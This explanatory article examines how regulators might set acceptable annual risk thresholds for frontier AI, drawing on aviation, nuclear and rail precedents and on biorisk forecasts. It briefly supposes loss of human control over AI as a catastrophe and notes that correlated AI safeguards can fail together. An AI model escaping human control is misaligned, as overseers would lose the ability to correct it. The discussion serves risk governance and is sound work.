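# How much annual risk from AI is acceptable: setting a threshold without a settled benchmark

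## What annual risk is and how it accumulates

Annual risk is the probability that a specified harm happens within one year or, in another common usage, the expected amount of that harm in a year. Engineers express the danger from dikes, chemical plants and reactors this way so that they can compare hazards over the same period. Researchers have recently begun to do the same for artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Such systems might help someone mount a large cyberattack or acquire a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that humans could lose control of them. An acceptability threshold is the annual risk above which a regulator, a company or a society judges a deployment, or a set of deployments, unacceptable.

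A modeller who estimates that AI systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year has no agreed figure to compare it with. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for AI, and that uses such as emergency response and clinical triage have no accident record from which to derive one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments declared that they would identify the points at which AI risks become severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of such thresholds.

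The 1% estimate is also open to dispute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system used in open-ended settings. A better model would narrow the dispute about the estimate but would not settle whether a 1% risk is too high.

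### Estimates, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The modeller's 1% is a risk estimate that further evidence can correct, whereas a threshold is a decision about how much risk people will accept. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) deliberately separate the two, setting out how to produce the estimate and leaving the level of tolerance to policymakers.

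*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which an organisation estimates the risk and compares the result with a limit it has already fixed. If the estimate is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats the exercise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses a risk. Fixing the limit first matters, according to Koessler and colleagues, because a company that already knows its estimate has a strong incentive to argue that the estimate is acceptable. But they concede that a limit fixed in advance gives the company a reason to bias the estimate downwards.

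Most of the thresholds that AI companies have published are capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards and stand in for levels of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. This definition doesn't specify a probability or an amount of harm. One trigger in the policy of Magic, a smaller developer, is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, but that number measures what the model can do rather than the level of risk.

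The same ability can go with very different risks. How many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it and how well their targets are defended all affect the chance of harm, and none of them is a property of the model. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and reject them as its output. Koessler and colleagues agree that a limit on risk is the more principled of the two. They still advise companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where those should lie, because present estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. (Laws also use compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations spent on training a model. These are a cruder stand-in again, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.)

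### Four measures of a year's harm

A threshold on risk needs a unit. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the engineering convention, which is to multiply the yearly probability of each unwanted event by its consequences and add up the results for all the scenarios considered. Other measures keep more detail, and two hypothetical hazards illustrate the differences. In a country of ten million people, faulty medical chatbots kill 100 people a year, one at a time. About every hundred years, an AI-assisted attack on the same country's water supply kills 10,000 people at once.

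Individual risk is the annual probability that a hazard kills a particular person. If everyone is equally exposed, it is 1 in 100,000 for both the chatbots and the water attack.

Expected annual harm is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average harm per event. For the chatbots, that is 100 events with one death each, and for the attack, 0.01 events with 10,000 deaths each, so the expected harm is 100 deaths a year in both cases. Expected deaths also equal individual risk multiplied by the number of people exposed, according to *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

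Societal risk is the annual probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, it is zero for the chatbots and about 1% for the water attack.

An F–N curve shows societal risk across event sizes by plotting the annual frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people against N. The chatbots' curve starts at 100 events a year for N = 1 and falls to zero at N = 2. The attack's curve stays at 0.01 events a year from N = 1 to N = 10,000.

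So two hazards can have the same individual risk and expected harm but still differ in kind. As TU Delft notes, the same expected value can come from many small events or a few enormous ones. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains why some regulators limit both individual and societal risk. The limit on individual risk keeps particular people from bearing a disproportionate share of the danger, and the limit on societal risk guards against large accidents.

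For AI, the choice of measure is still open. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for using expected harm as the basic measure whenever a person misuses a system, and for separately estimating the harm that would have occurred without AI. Models of the most extreme outcomes tend not to count victims. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as the catastrophe and computes only its probability. If an event would kill everyone, the measures partly coincide, because each person's individual risk from the event equals its probability.

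### Adding up deployments and years

Cumulative annual risk is the total annual risk that a population bears from all AI systems, uses and pathways combined. According to a summary by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative of a 2025 meeting at Oxford on risk tiers for AI (AIGI, 2025), scholars mostly examine one company's risk management at a time, while society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. Computing the total comes before the separate question of how to divide a permitted total among those companies.

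Take N deployments, each with annual probability p of causing the harm, and assume that they fail independently of one another. A single deployment gets through the year without the harm with probability 1 − p. All N of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one causes the harm is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 deployments at 1 in 100,000 a year, P is 0.995%, or about 1%. Over ten years, that becomes 10,000 deployment-years, and the formula gives about 9.5%. Simply adding the risks gives 10%, because addition double-counts cases in which two deployments fail. The gap widens as the total grows.

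| Deployments, each at 1 in 100,000 a year | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Each deployment is the same in every row. A developer who shows that a product meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 has addressed only the top row, but the row that applies depends on how many copies are running worldwide.

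The same reasoning works for time that does not come in whole years. A hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cut a period t into very many short slices, multiply together the chances of getting through each slice unharmed, and the product approaches e^(−ht), where e is the constant 2.718… The chance of harm during the period is therefore

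P = 1 − e^(−ht)

In Gan's example, the hazard is 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The formula can also be used to convert a probability into a total hazard. A 75% chance of catastrophe over some period corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, however that hazard is spread within the period. Hazards are easier to work with than probabilities because hazards from different months or independent sources can be added together, and only the total needs to be converted to a probability.

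The simple form assumes that h stays constant. Insurers make the same assumption in the compound Poisson process, a model in which accidents arrive at random at a steady average rate and each does an amount of damage drawn from a fixed distribution. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows that model for harmful AI events and calls it simplistic. The model is convenient because it is memoryless, meaning that ten years without an accident do not change the chance of one in the eleventh. This is a strong assumption for a technology that changes every few months.

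### When deployments fail together

The table's other strong assumption is that deployments fail independently. We can compare two extreme cases for the 1,000 deployments, assuming for illustration that each one that fails causes ten deaths. In the first, every deployment has its own model and its own faults. In the second, all of them run the same model, and whatever makes one fail makes all of them fail at once. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several components together.

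| | Independent failures | One shared model, all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of any failure | about 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths when it happens | 10, almost always | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Annual chance of 1,000 deaths or more | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |

Compared with independent deployments, the shared model makes failures a thousand times rarer but a thousand times larger, so expected harm is the same. A regulator who limits the chance of any failure will prefer the shared model, and one who limits expected harm will be indifferent. Only a regulator who limits societal risk, meaning the risk of large events, will prefer independent deployments. Applying the formula for independent deployments to the shared model would overstate how often failures occur and leave out the chance of a very large one.

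Real deployments fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failures, and even a modest shared risk accounts for most of the chance that many fail together. If a tenth of each deployment's risk came from a shared fault and the rest from local ones, the annual chance of any failure would still be about 0.9%, close to the figure for independent failures, but the annual chance of all thousand failing at once would be 1 in 1,000,000. Under full independence, the chance of even three failing in the same year is about 1 in 6,000,000.

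The shared part is probably substantial. A few models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one of them can spread to every application that depends on it. On a smaller scale, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how AI agents that work together can fail simultaneously on the same input if they all use one base model.

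The evidence suggests that buying AI models from several companies does less to prevent shared failures than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those correlations probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction; two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would show a perfect correlation without sharing any flaw. *Why Better Models Can Create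 Riskier Systems* (2026) put AI agents into simulated financial markets and found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. If that holds elsewhere, the problem grows as models improve. However, none of these studies measured catastrophes, and nobody knows how to turn a correlation between wrong answers into the fraction of catastrophic risk that deployments share.

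Correlation has the opposite effect with safeguards. Suppose a dangerous request must get past two filters, each of which misses 1 in 1,000. If the filters fail independently, 1 request in 1,000,000 gets through both, but if they miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and 1 in 1,000 gets through. In a software engineering experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write, protect and test software, reports a recent repetition with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Their failures also overlapped substantially. Multiplying the miss rates of several AI safeguards as if they were independent will therefore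 underestimate the risk, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### From a failure rate to a year of use

Estimates of a deployment's annual risk often start from a test that counts failures per query. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 9,000 queries would produce no dangerous answers 99% of the time. At 100 million queries a day, the same model would give about 100 dangerous answers daily, or 36,500 a year.

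*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does this kind of calculation with measured rates. Broadwater gave four language models 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, first running each prompt three times, as a conventional test might, and then 100 times. On the short test, all four models had fairly high average safety scores, between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Over 100 runs, every model failed some of the time, including on prompts where the short test had found no failures. He projected the results for two of the models to 100,000 queries, which gave 5,361 harmful responses for Gemma 3N, a small Google model, and 1,262 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When he also counted cases in which the model merely failed to refuse, the figures rose to 19,504 and 1,715, and the gap between the models grew from about fourfold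 to elevenfold. Because the definition of harm can change the results this much, an annual risk figure means little unless it specifies the harm it refers to.

These rates apply to prompts that a benchmark's designers chose for their risk, so multiplying them by a company's whole traffic would be wrong. The formula needs the volume of similar requests, which outsiders seldom know. Broadwater presents the formula as a first approximation for independent queries, but calculating the expected number of failures this way doesn't require independence, only a stable average rate. Correlation changes how the failures cluster, and therefore the chance that a given year has none.

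The risk of rare failures is also hard to estimate, because no test can be as large as the deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a test set of billions of queries as intractable. It instead measures how likely each query in a smaller test set is to draw out the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the far larger number that users will send. The extrapolation holds only as long as users' future queries are similar to those sampled for the test.

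A failed response also does not necessarily cause harm. If each of the 36,500 dangerous answers a year had a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the annual probability would be about 0.4%. If the number of users doubled, it would rise to roughly 0.7%, even with the same model and test score. Occupational safety uses a measure that does not rise just because exposure does. This is the fatal accident rate, which NTNU defines as expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Aviation likewise measures risk per flight-hour. Such rates are good for comparing activities, but a population's annual risk still depends on the number of hours, or queries, in the year.

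### Why a year may be the wrong unit

An annual figure stays useful for a long time when the hazard is much the same from year to year, such as the chance that a river overtops its dike. When the hazard changes within months, an annual figure averages over periods that have little in common. The formula still holds if the total hazard over the period, H, replaces ht, so that P = 1 − e^(−H), but H does not show when in the period the danger occurs.

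*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an 18-month burst of AI development with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows it down. That figure is based on forecasters' judgement, not measurement. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so the average monthly hazard in those months is 15 times the average in the 15 months before. Spreading the total evenly gives an annual risk of about 60%, which doesn't describe any part of the period. The risk is about 24% over the first twelve months, if the early hazard is level, and about 65% over the final three. An assessor who measured the risk in month six and quoted it as an annual rate would greatly understate the risk to come.

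One reason to state a limit by the month is to stop a company from concentrating a year's risk in a short period. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the example of a rule requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) per month. A company that stayed right at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. An annual limit of 11% would permit the same total, but the company could incur all of it in a single month, such as the month it switched on a much stronger model. However, a monthly limit requires a fresh estimate every month, and it doesn't cap the total, which passes 16% after 18 months at 1%.

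## Whose risk the threshold limits

The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month would apply to each company separately, so ten companies at the cap would together run a risk of nearly 10% a month. Every threshold is ambiguous until someone defines its scope, the set of systems whose combined risk must stay below it. It could cover a single model, one company's systems, all the AI in a jurisdiction or all the AI in the world.

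Suppose ten companies in four countries each run five models, and a rule allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some catastrophe. The total risk the rule permits depends on whether it applies to each model, each company, each country, or all of them combined.

| The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to | Number of separate allowances | Worldwide risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 50 | about 1 in 200 |
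| Each company | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Each country's companies | 4 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| The whole world | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the threshold limits the world's total annual risk to 1 in 10,000, an equal split allows each company about 1 in 100,000 and each model about 1 in 500,000.

The split works even if the companies' models tend to fail together. Adding the companies' individual risks never understates the total, so ten companies at 1 in 100,000 each can't together exceed 1 in 10,000. If their failures overlap, the true total is lower and the shares are stricter than they need to be. The split can still miss harm that involves more than one company. An attacker might plan with one company's model and write malicious code with another's, and each company might leave that attack out of its estimate.

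A limit for each country is also ambiguous, because a government can limit the risk that its companies create or the risk that its residents bear. In the example, each country's companies stay within 1 in 10,000. But if the catastrophe would cross borders, as an epidemic would, residents of all four countries face the combined risk of 1 in 2,500.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the broadest scope in principle, defining risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. Under the framework, regulators would set this tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, and until they do, each developer would state its own. One example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Applied to all such models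 together, the limit caps the total chance at 10% a year, but if ten developers each applied it to their own models and reached it, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65% a year, assuming independence.

### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is a total permitted risk that a regulator divides into parts. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, divides a single system's budget among its data, hardware and models, and requires each part to stay within its share. This is stricter than limiting only the total. If each share is 1 unit, a system with risks of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 breaks the rule even though its total of 2.5 is within the budget of 3.

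The same arithmetic would work for companies. A company that exceeded its share would be in breach even in a year when its rivals' caution kept the total low. A regulator could avoid that by letting companies trade unused shares, although one company might then buy most of the permitted risk.

Deciding how large each share should be is harder. If ten companies split a 1 in 10,000 budget equally, each gets 1 in 100,000, whether it serves a hundred million people or a few thousand. A company could nearly double its allowance by splitting in two. Each new company would also shrink the others' shares, so a product that complied last year could break the rule this year without having changed.

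Allocating the budget by use would give 6 in 100,000 to a company that handles 60% of all queries. That makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but less sense for a catastrophe that a single attacker could cause, because the number of ordinary queries a model handles doesn't change how useful it is to that attacker. Allocating by use would also favour incumbents and leave almost nothing for a company that runs a powerful model only inside its own laboratory, where a loss of control might begin.

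A regulator could instead allow more risk to the companies whose products do the most good. This rule comes closest to reflecting why people accept technological risks at all, but companies hold most of the evidence about their products' benefits and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The same ability can also be both useful and dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives the example of biological research skills that speed up drug discovery and might also help someone build a weapon. An epidemic caused by such a weapon would endanger many more people than the patients who gain from a new drug.

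The simplest method is to approve deployments in the order companies apply until the budget runs out. If the first applicant takes 8 in 100,000, the other nine must share the remaining 2 in 100,000, even if one of them has a much safer product. Companies would therefore hurry to apply, which a safety rule shouldn't encourage.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, nobody can recall every copy. Under any of these methods, the model's risk then counts against the budget every year, at least until better defences or newer tools make it irrelevant.

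### Absolute and marginal limits

An absolute limit applies to the total risk, whatever its source, while a marginal limit applies only to what a system adds to a stated baseline. If the annual chance of a large cyberattack is 2% without a new model and 2.1% with it, the absolute risk is 2.1% and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. A marginal limit of 0.2 percentage points would allow the model. An absolute limit of 1% would rule it out, along with every other model that leaves the chance of an attack above 1%.

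French rail regulation is a precedent for judging a new system against what already exists. Safety engineers often call the principle GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", while French officials use GAME, "overall at least equivalent". Article 3 of the French prime minister's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) applies it to metros, trams and similar systems. A new system's overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties must at least match the existing level or that of comparable systems already in service. The comparison must account for progress in engineering practice, so the standard tightens as the field improves.

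STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, doesn't let the builders of a new tram line count road deaths avoided when people switch from cars as part of the tram's safety. According to STRMTG, allowing that would inevitably make future systems less safe. Builders also can't use a reduction in expected harm, such as fewer pedestrians hit one at a time, to make up for a rise in societal risk, such as a greater danger of derailments or fires that can hurt many people at once.

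STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) sets out how France now applies the same principle to driverless road transport. The principle is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because STRMTG accepts a comparison only with a reference system that has a good operating record and that state inspectors have approved. If an innovation has no such predecessor, its builders can't rely on comparison and may have to show by explicit risk analysis that they meet a safety target fixed beforehand. A model that can write software, advise on chemistry and act as an autonomous agent has no obvious predecessor, so even under the French approach its developer would probably have to meet an absolute target. The principle also limits the risk from each system but not the number of systems, so a city with ten equally safe tram lines has roughly ten times the risk of a city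 with one.

### Which baseline developers use

A developer could measure marginal risk against a world with no AI, against the tools available on a fixed date, or against the models that rivals offer today. Suppose the annual risk of some attack would be 0.3% with no AI, 0.35% with the tools available in 2021, 0.9% with rivals' current models, and 0.95% once the developer adds its own. The new model's marginal risk is then 0.65, 0.6 or 0.05 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If the limit on marginal risk were 0.1 points, the developer could release the model only by using its rivals' current models as the baseline.

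When the Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' policies in June 2025, most used some version of the current market as their baseline. Microsoft considered what a model added to currently available tools and information, including models with published weights. Amazon looked for a "material" advantage over public research or existing tools. Meta asked whether a model enabled an outcome that existing resources, including other frontier models, did not. Anthropic was the exception, using a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk before safeguards.

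Rivals' behaviour could also affect a company's safeguards. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It first had to confirm rigorously that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep stronger protections than its competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause, under which it would stay more cautious than the other developer and argue for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

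Under the French rail rule, a newcomer has to meet a higher standard as others improve their safety. If the baseline is rivals' current models, however, one rival's dangerous release can lower the standard for everyone else.

### The boiling frog and the reply

Critics of marginal limits warn that society may not notice risk building up gradually. If each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, every increase can be small while the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Similarly, Campos and colleagues say that company policies without a defined risk tolerance can let risk rise continuously.

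Suppose an industry releases 20 models a year, and the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 0.3%. One possible rule lets each model add at most 0.01 percentage points to that risk. Another lets each model raise the risk by at most 5% of its current level, which is only 0.015 points for the first model.

| Models released | Annual risk if each adds 0.01 points | Annual risk if each adds 5% of the current level |
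|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 (one year) | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 40 (two years) | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 60 (three years) | 0.9% | 5.6% |

Every one of these models passes its test, even though under the 5% rule the sixtieth adds about 0.27 points, nearly as much as the entire risk at the start. If the companies shared an allowance of 0.1 points above the starting level, models that each add 0.01 points would use it up by the tenth release, halfway through the first year.

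Defenders of marginal limits reply that withholding a model prevents no harm if it adds nothing to what is already available. If anyone can download an equally capable model, an attacker who is denied one company's model will use the downloadable one, and the company's other customers will lose a useful product. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer whose competitors ignore it, and that dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI.

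The reply is correct about a company that can't influence its rivals, provided that the rival model is as useful to attackers and will stay available. But it fails if every company relies on it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and the annual risk is 0.3% if neither releases and 0.9% if either or both do. Once both have released, neither company's marginal test shows any added risk, because the risk would be 0.9% even without its model. Yet together they have added 0.6 percentage points. The first release should have failed the test, but if one careless company releases anyway, every other company then passes.

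Unlike either company, a regulator that can restrain both can prevent the 0.6 points. That is a good reason for regulators to cap the total against a fixed baseline, even if individual companies use marginal limits for particular releases. The case for the cap is weaker when the dangerous model comes from outside the regulator's jurisdiction, because then the regulator can't prevent the increase either.

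### Epidemic risk before and after AI

Epidemics are a hard case for absolute limits because people could cause one without help from AI. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

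The table compares the median expert's answers with a strict limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year. It applies the limit first to the total and then to the increase over the first row.

| Situation | Annual risk | Total compared with the limit | Increase compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no assumption about AI | 0.3% | 30 times | – |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 150 times | 120 times |
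| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 125 times | 95 times |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 40 times | 10 times |

The risk in the first row already exceeds an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who applied that limit literally would have to reject every model, including one that cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. A marginal limit of the same size would allow that model but would still rule out the safeguarded AI in the last row. The safeguards in that row also depend on people other than AI developers, because they combine protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, with a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If the screening law lowers the risk, the regulator still has to decide whether AI companies may release riskier models as a result.

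The 0.3% is the experts' forecast for 2028 and includes some chance that AI would be dangerous by then, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI. If they had put that chance at 10%, and the risk in that event at 1.5%, the risk without dangerous AI would be about 0.17%, and AI would account for the other 0.13 percentage points. This split is rough because medians from a survey don't combine exactly. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that AI could raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Its web summary gives lower figures, 0.1% and 0.6%. Both starting probabilities are at least ten times the strict limit, and they cover only lone attackers.

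Not everyone agrees that the baseline is so high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), a later survey by the same institute, asked 77 experts and forecasters a similar question, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so at least a quarter of respondents put the total risk below 1 in 10,000.

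How much AI adds is even less clear. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk had risen to 1.5%. Yet the later panel, surveyed after o3's result, still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels had different members and slightly different questions, but the gap suggests that forecasters worry less about a high score on a written test once it has happened than when it was hypothetical.

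In a laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The trial's results apply to the mid-2025 models, which more capable ones have since replaced.

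The choice of baseline can make the same increase look alarming or trivial. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That makes such an epidemic nearly seven times as likely and adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. But Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, who simulated severe outbreaks, estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Against that baseline, the increase is about 0.5%, and a rule that allowed each technology to add 1% to pandemic deaths would permit it.

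## Thresholds in aviation, nuclear power and automated driving, and whether they carry over to AI

The choice of baseline would matter less if AI regulators could borrow a settled limit from another industry. Aircraft designers work to a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators use annual figures such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Driverless cars have no equally well-known figure, but regulators can compare them with human drivers. These standards measure different things, and some rest on rough assumptions.

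### One in a billion per flight-hour

The aviation figure appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft. It applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight-hour or less. Milder conditions may be more frequent, so one that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers may occur about once in 10 million flight-hours.

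Aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight-hours and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that a new aircraft's systems should cause no more than 1 severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which they found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total.

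The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from an association of European regulators, says the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its systems alone would cause 1 severe accident per million hours, which was the rate for all causes in the original estimate. The starting rate is also uncertain. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-magazine article, puts it at about 4 accidents per million hours in the 1970s. By that estimate, the target for systems was a fourfold improvement, whereas by the regulators' estimate it only kept new aircraft from being worse than old ones.

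To get an annual risk, we multiply the risk per flight hour by the hours flown in a year. The table does this for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total.

| | Rate per flight-hour | Expected events a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition at its limit | 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 |
| 100 such conditions, all at their limits | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 |
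| Severe accidents from all causes, at the 1960s estimate | 1 in 1 million | 3 |

With all 100 conditions at their limits, the fleet would have about a 26% chance each year of at least one catastrophe from a systems failure. A passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face an individual risk of at most 1 in 100,000. "One in a billion" therefore describes a much smaller part of the risk than it seems to. The FAA warns that its values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

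Some of those rules don't depend on probability. With narrow exceptions, no single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. If designers can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure.

The figure also doesn't cover the 90% of severe accidents that the British regulators attributed to other causes, and the JAA excludes sabotage. The JAA says its methods don't directly apply to software, because nobody can assess the number or kind of errors that remain in a program after testing. Aviation regulators instead require a rigorous development process for software. For some cabin safety equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA could not define suitable evacuation scenarios from which to calculate a probability, so it required particular design features or reliability tests.

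### Nuclear limits on deaths and core damage

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a single plant as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Most of the regulator's work concerns what operators do to reduce risk further. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must keep reducing risk until they can show that the next improvement would cost disproportionately more than it was worth.

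The upper figure matches a proposal by Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote him setting the upper bound for nuclear power at the level of risk people normally accept in routine living, about 1 in 10,000 a year. His lower target for designers was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

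The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined its safety goals relative to other dangers. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit would be 5 in 10 million. Similarly, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These goals are policy, not regulation, but they have influenced later regulatory decisions.

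The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, shows how much the early proposals relied on comparisons. In 1976, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for a serious accident, defined as one with consequences similar to the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the committee proposed a fuller set of trial goals. For delayed cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and a goal of fewer than two.

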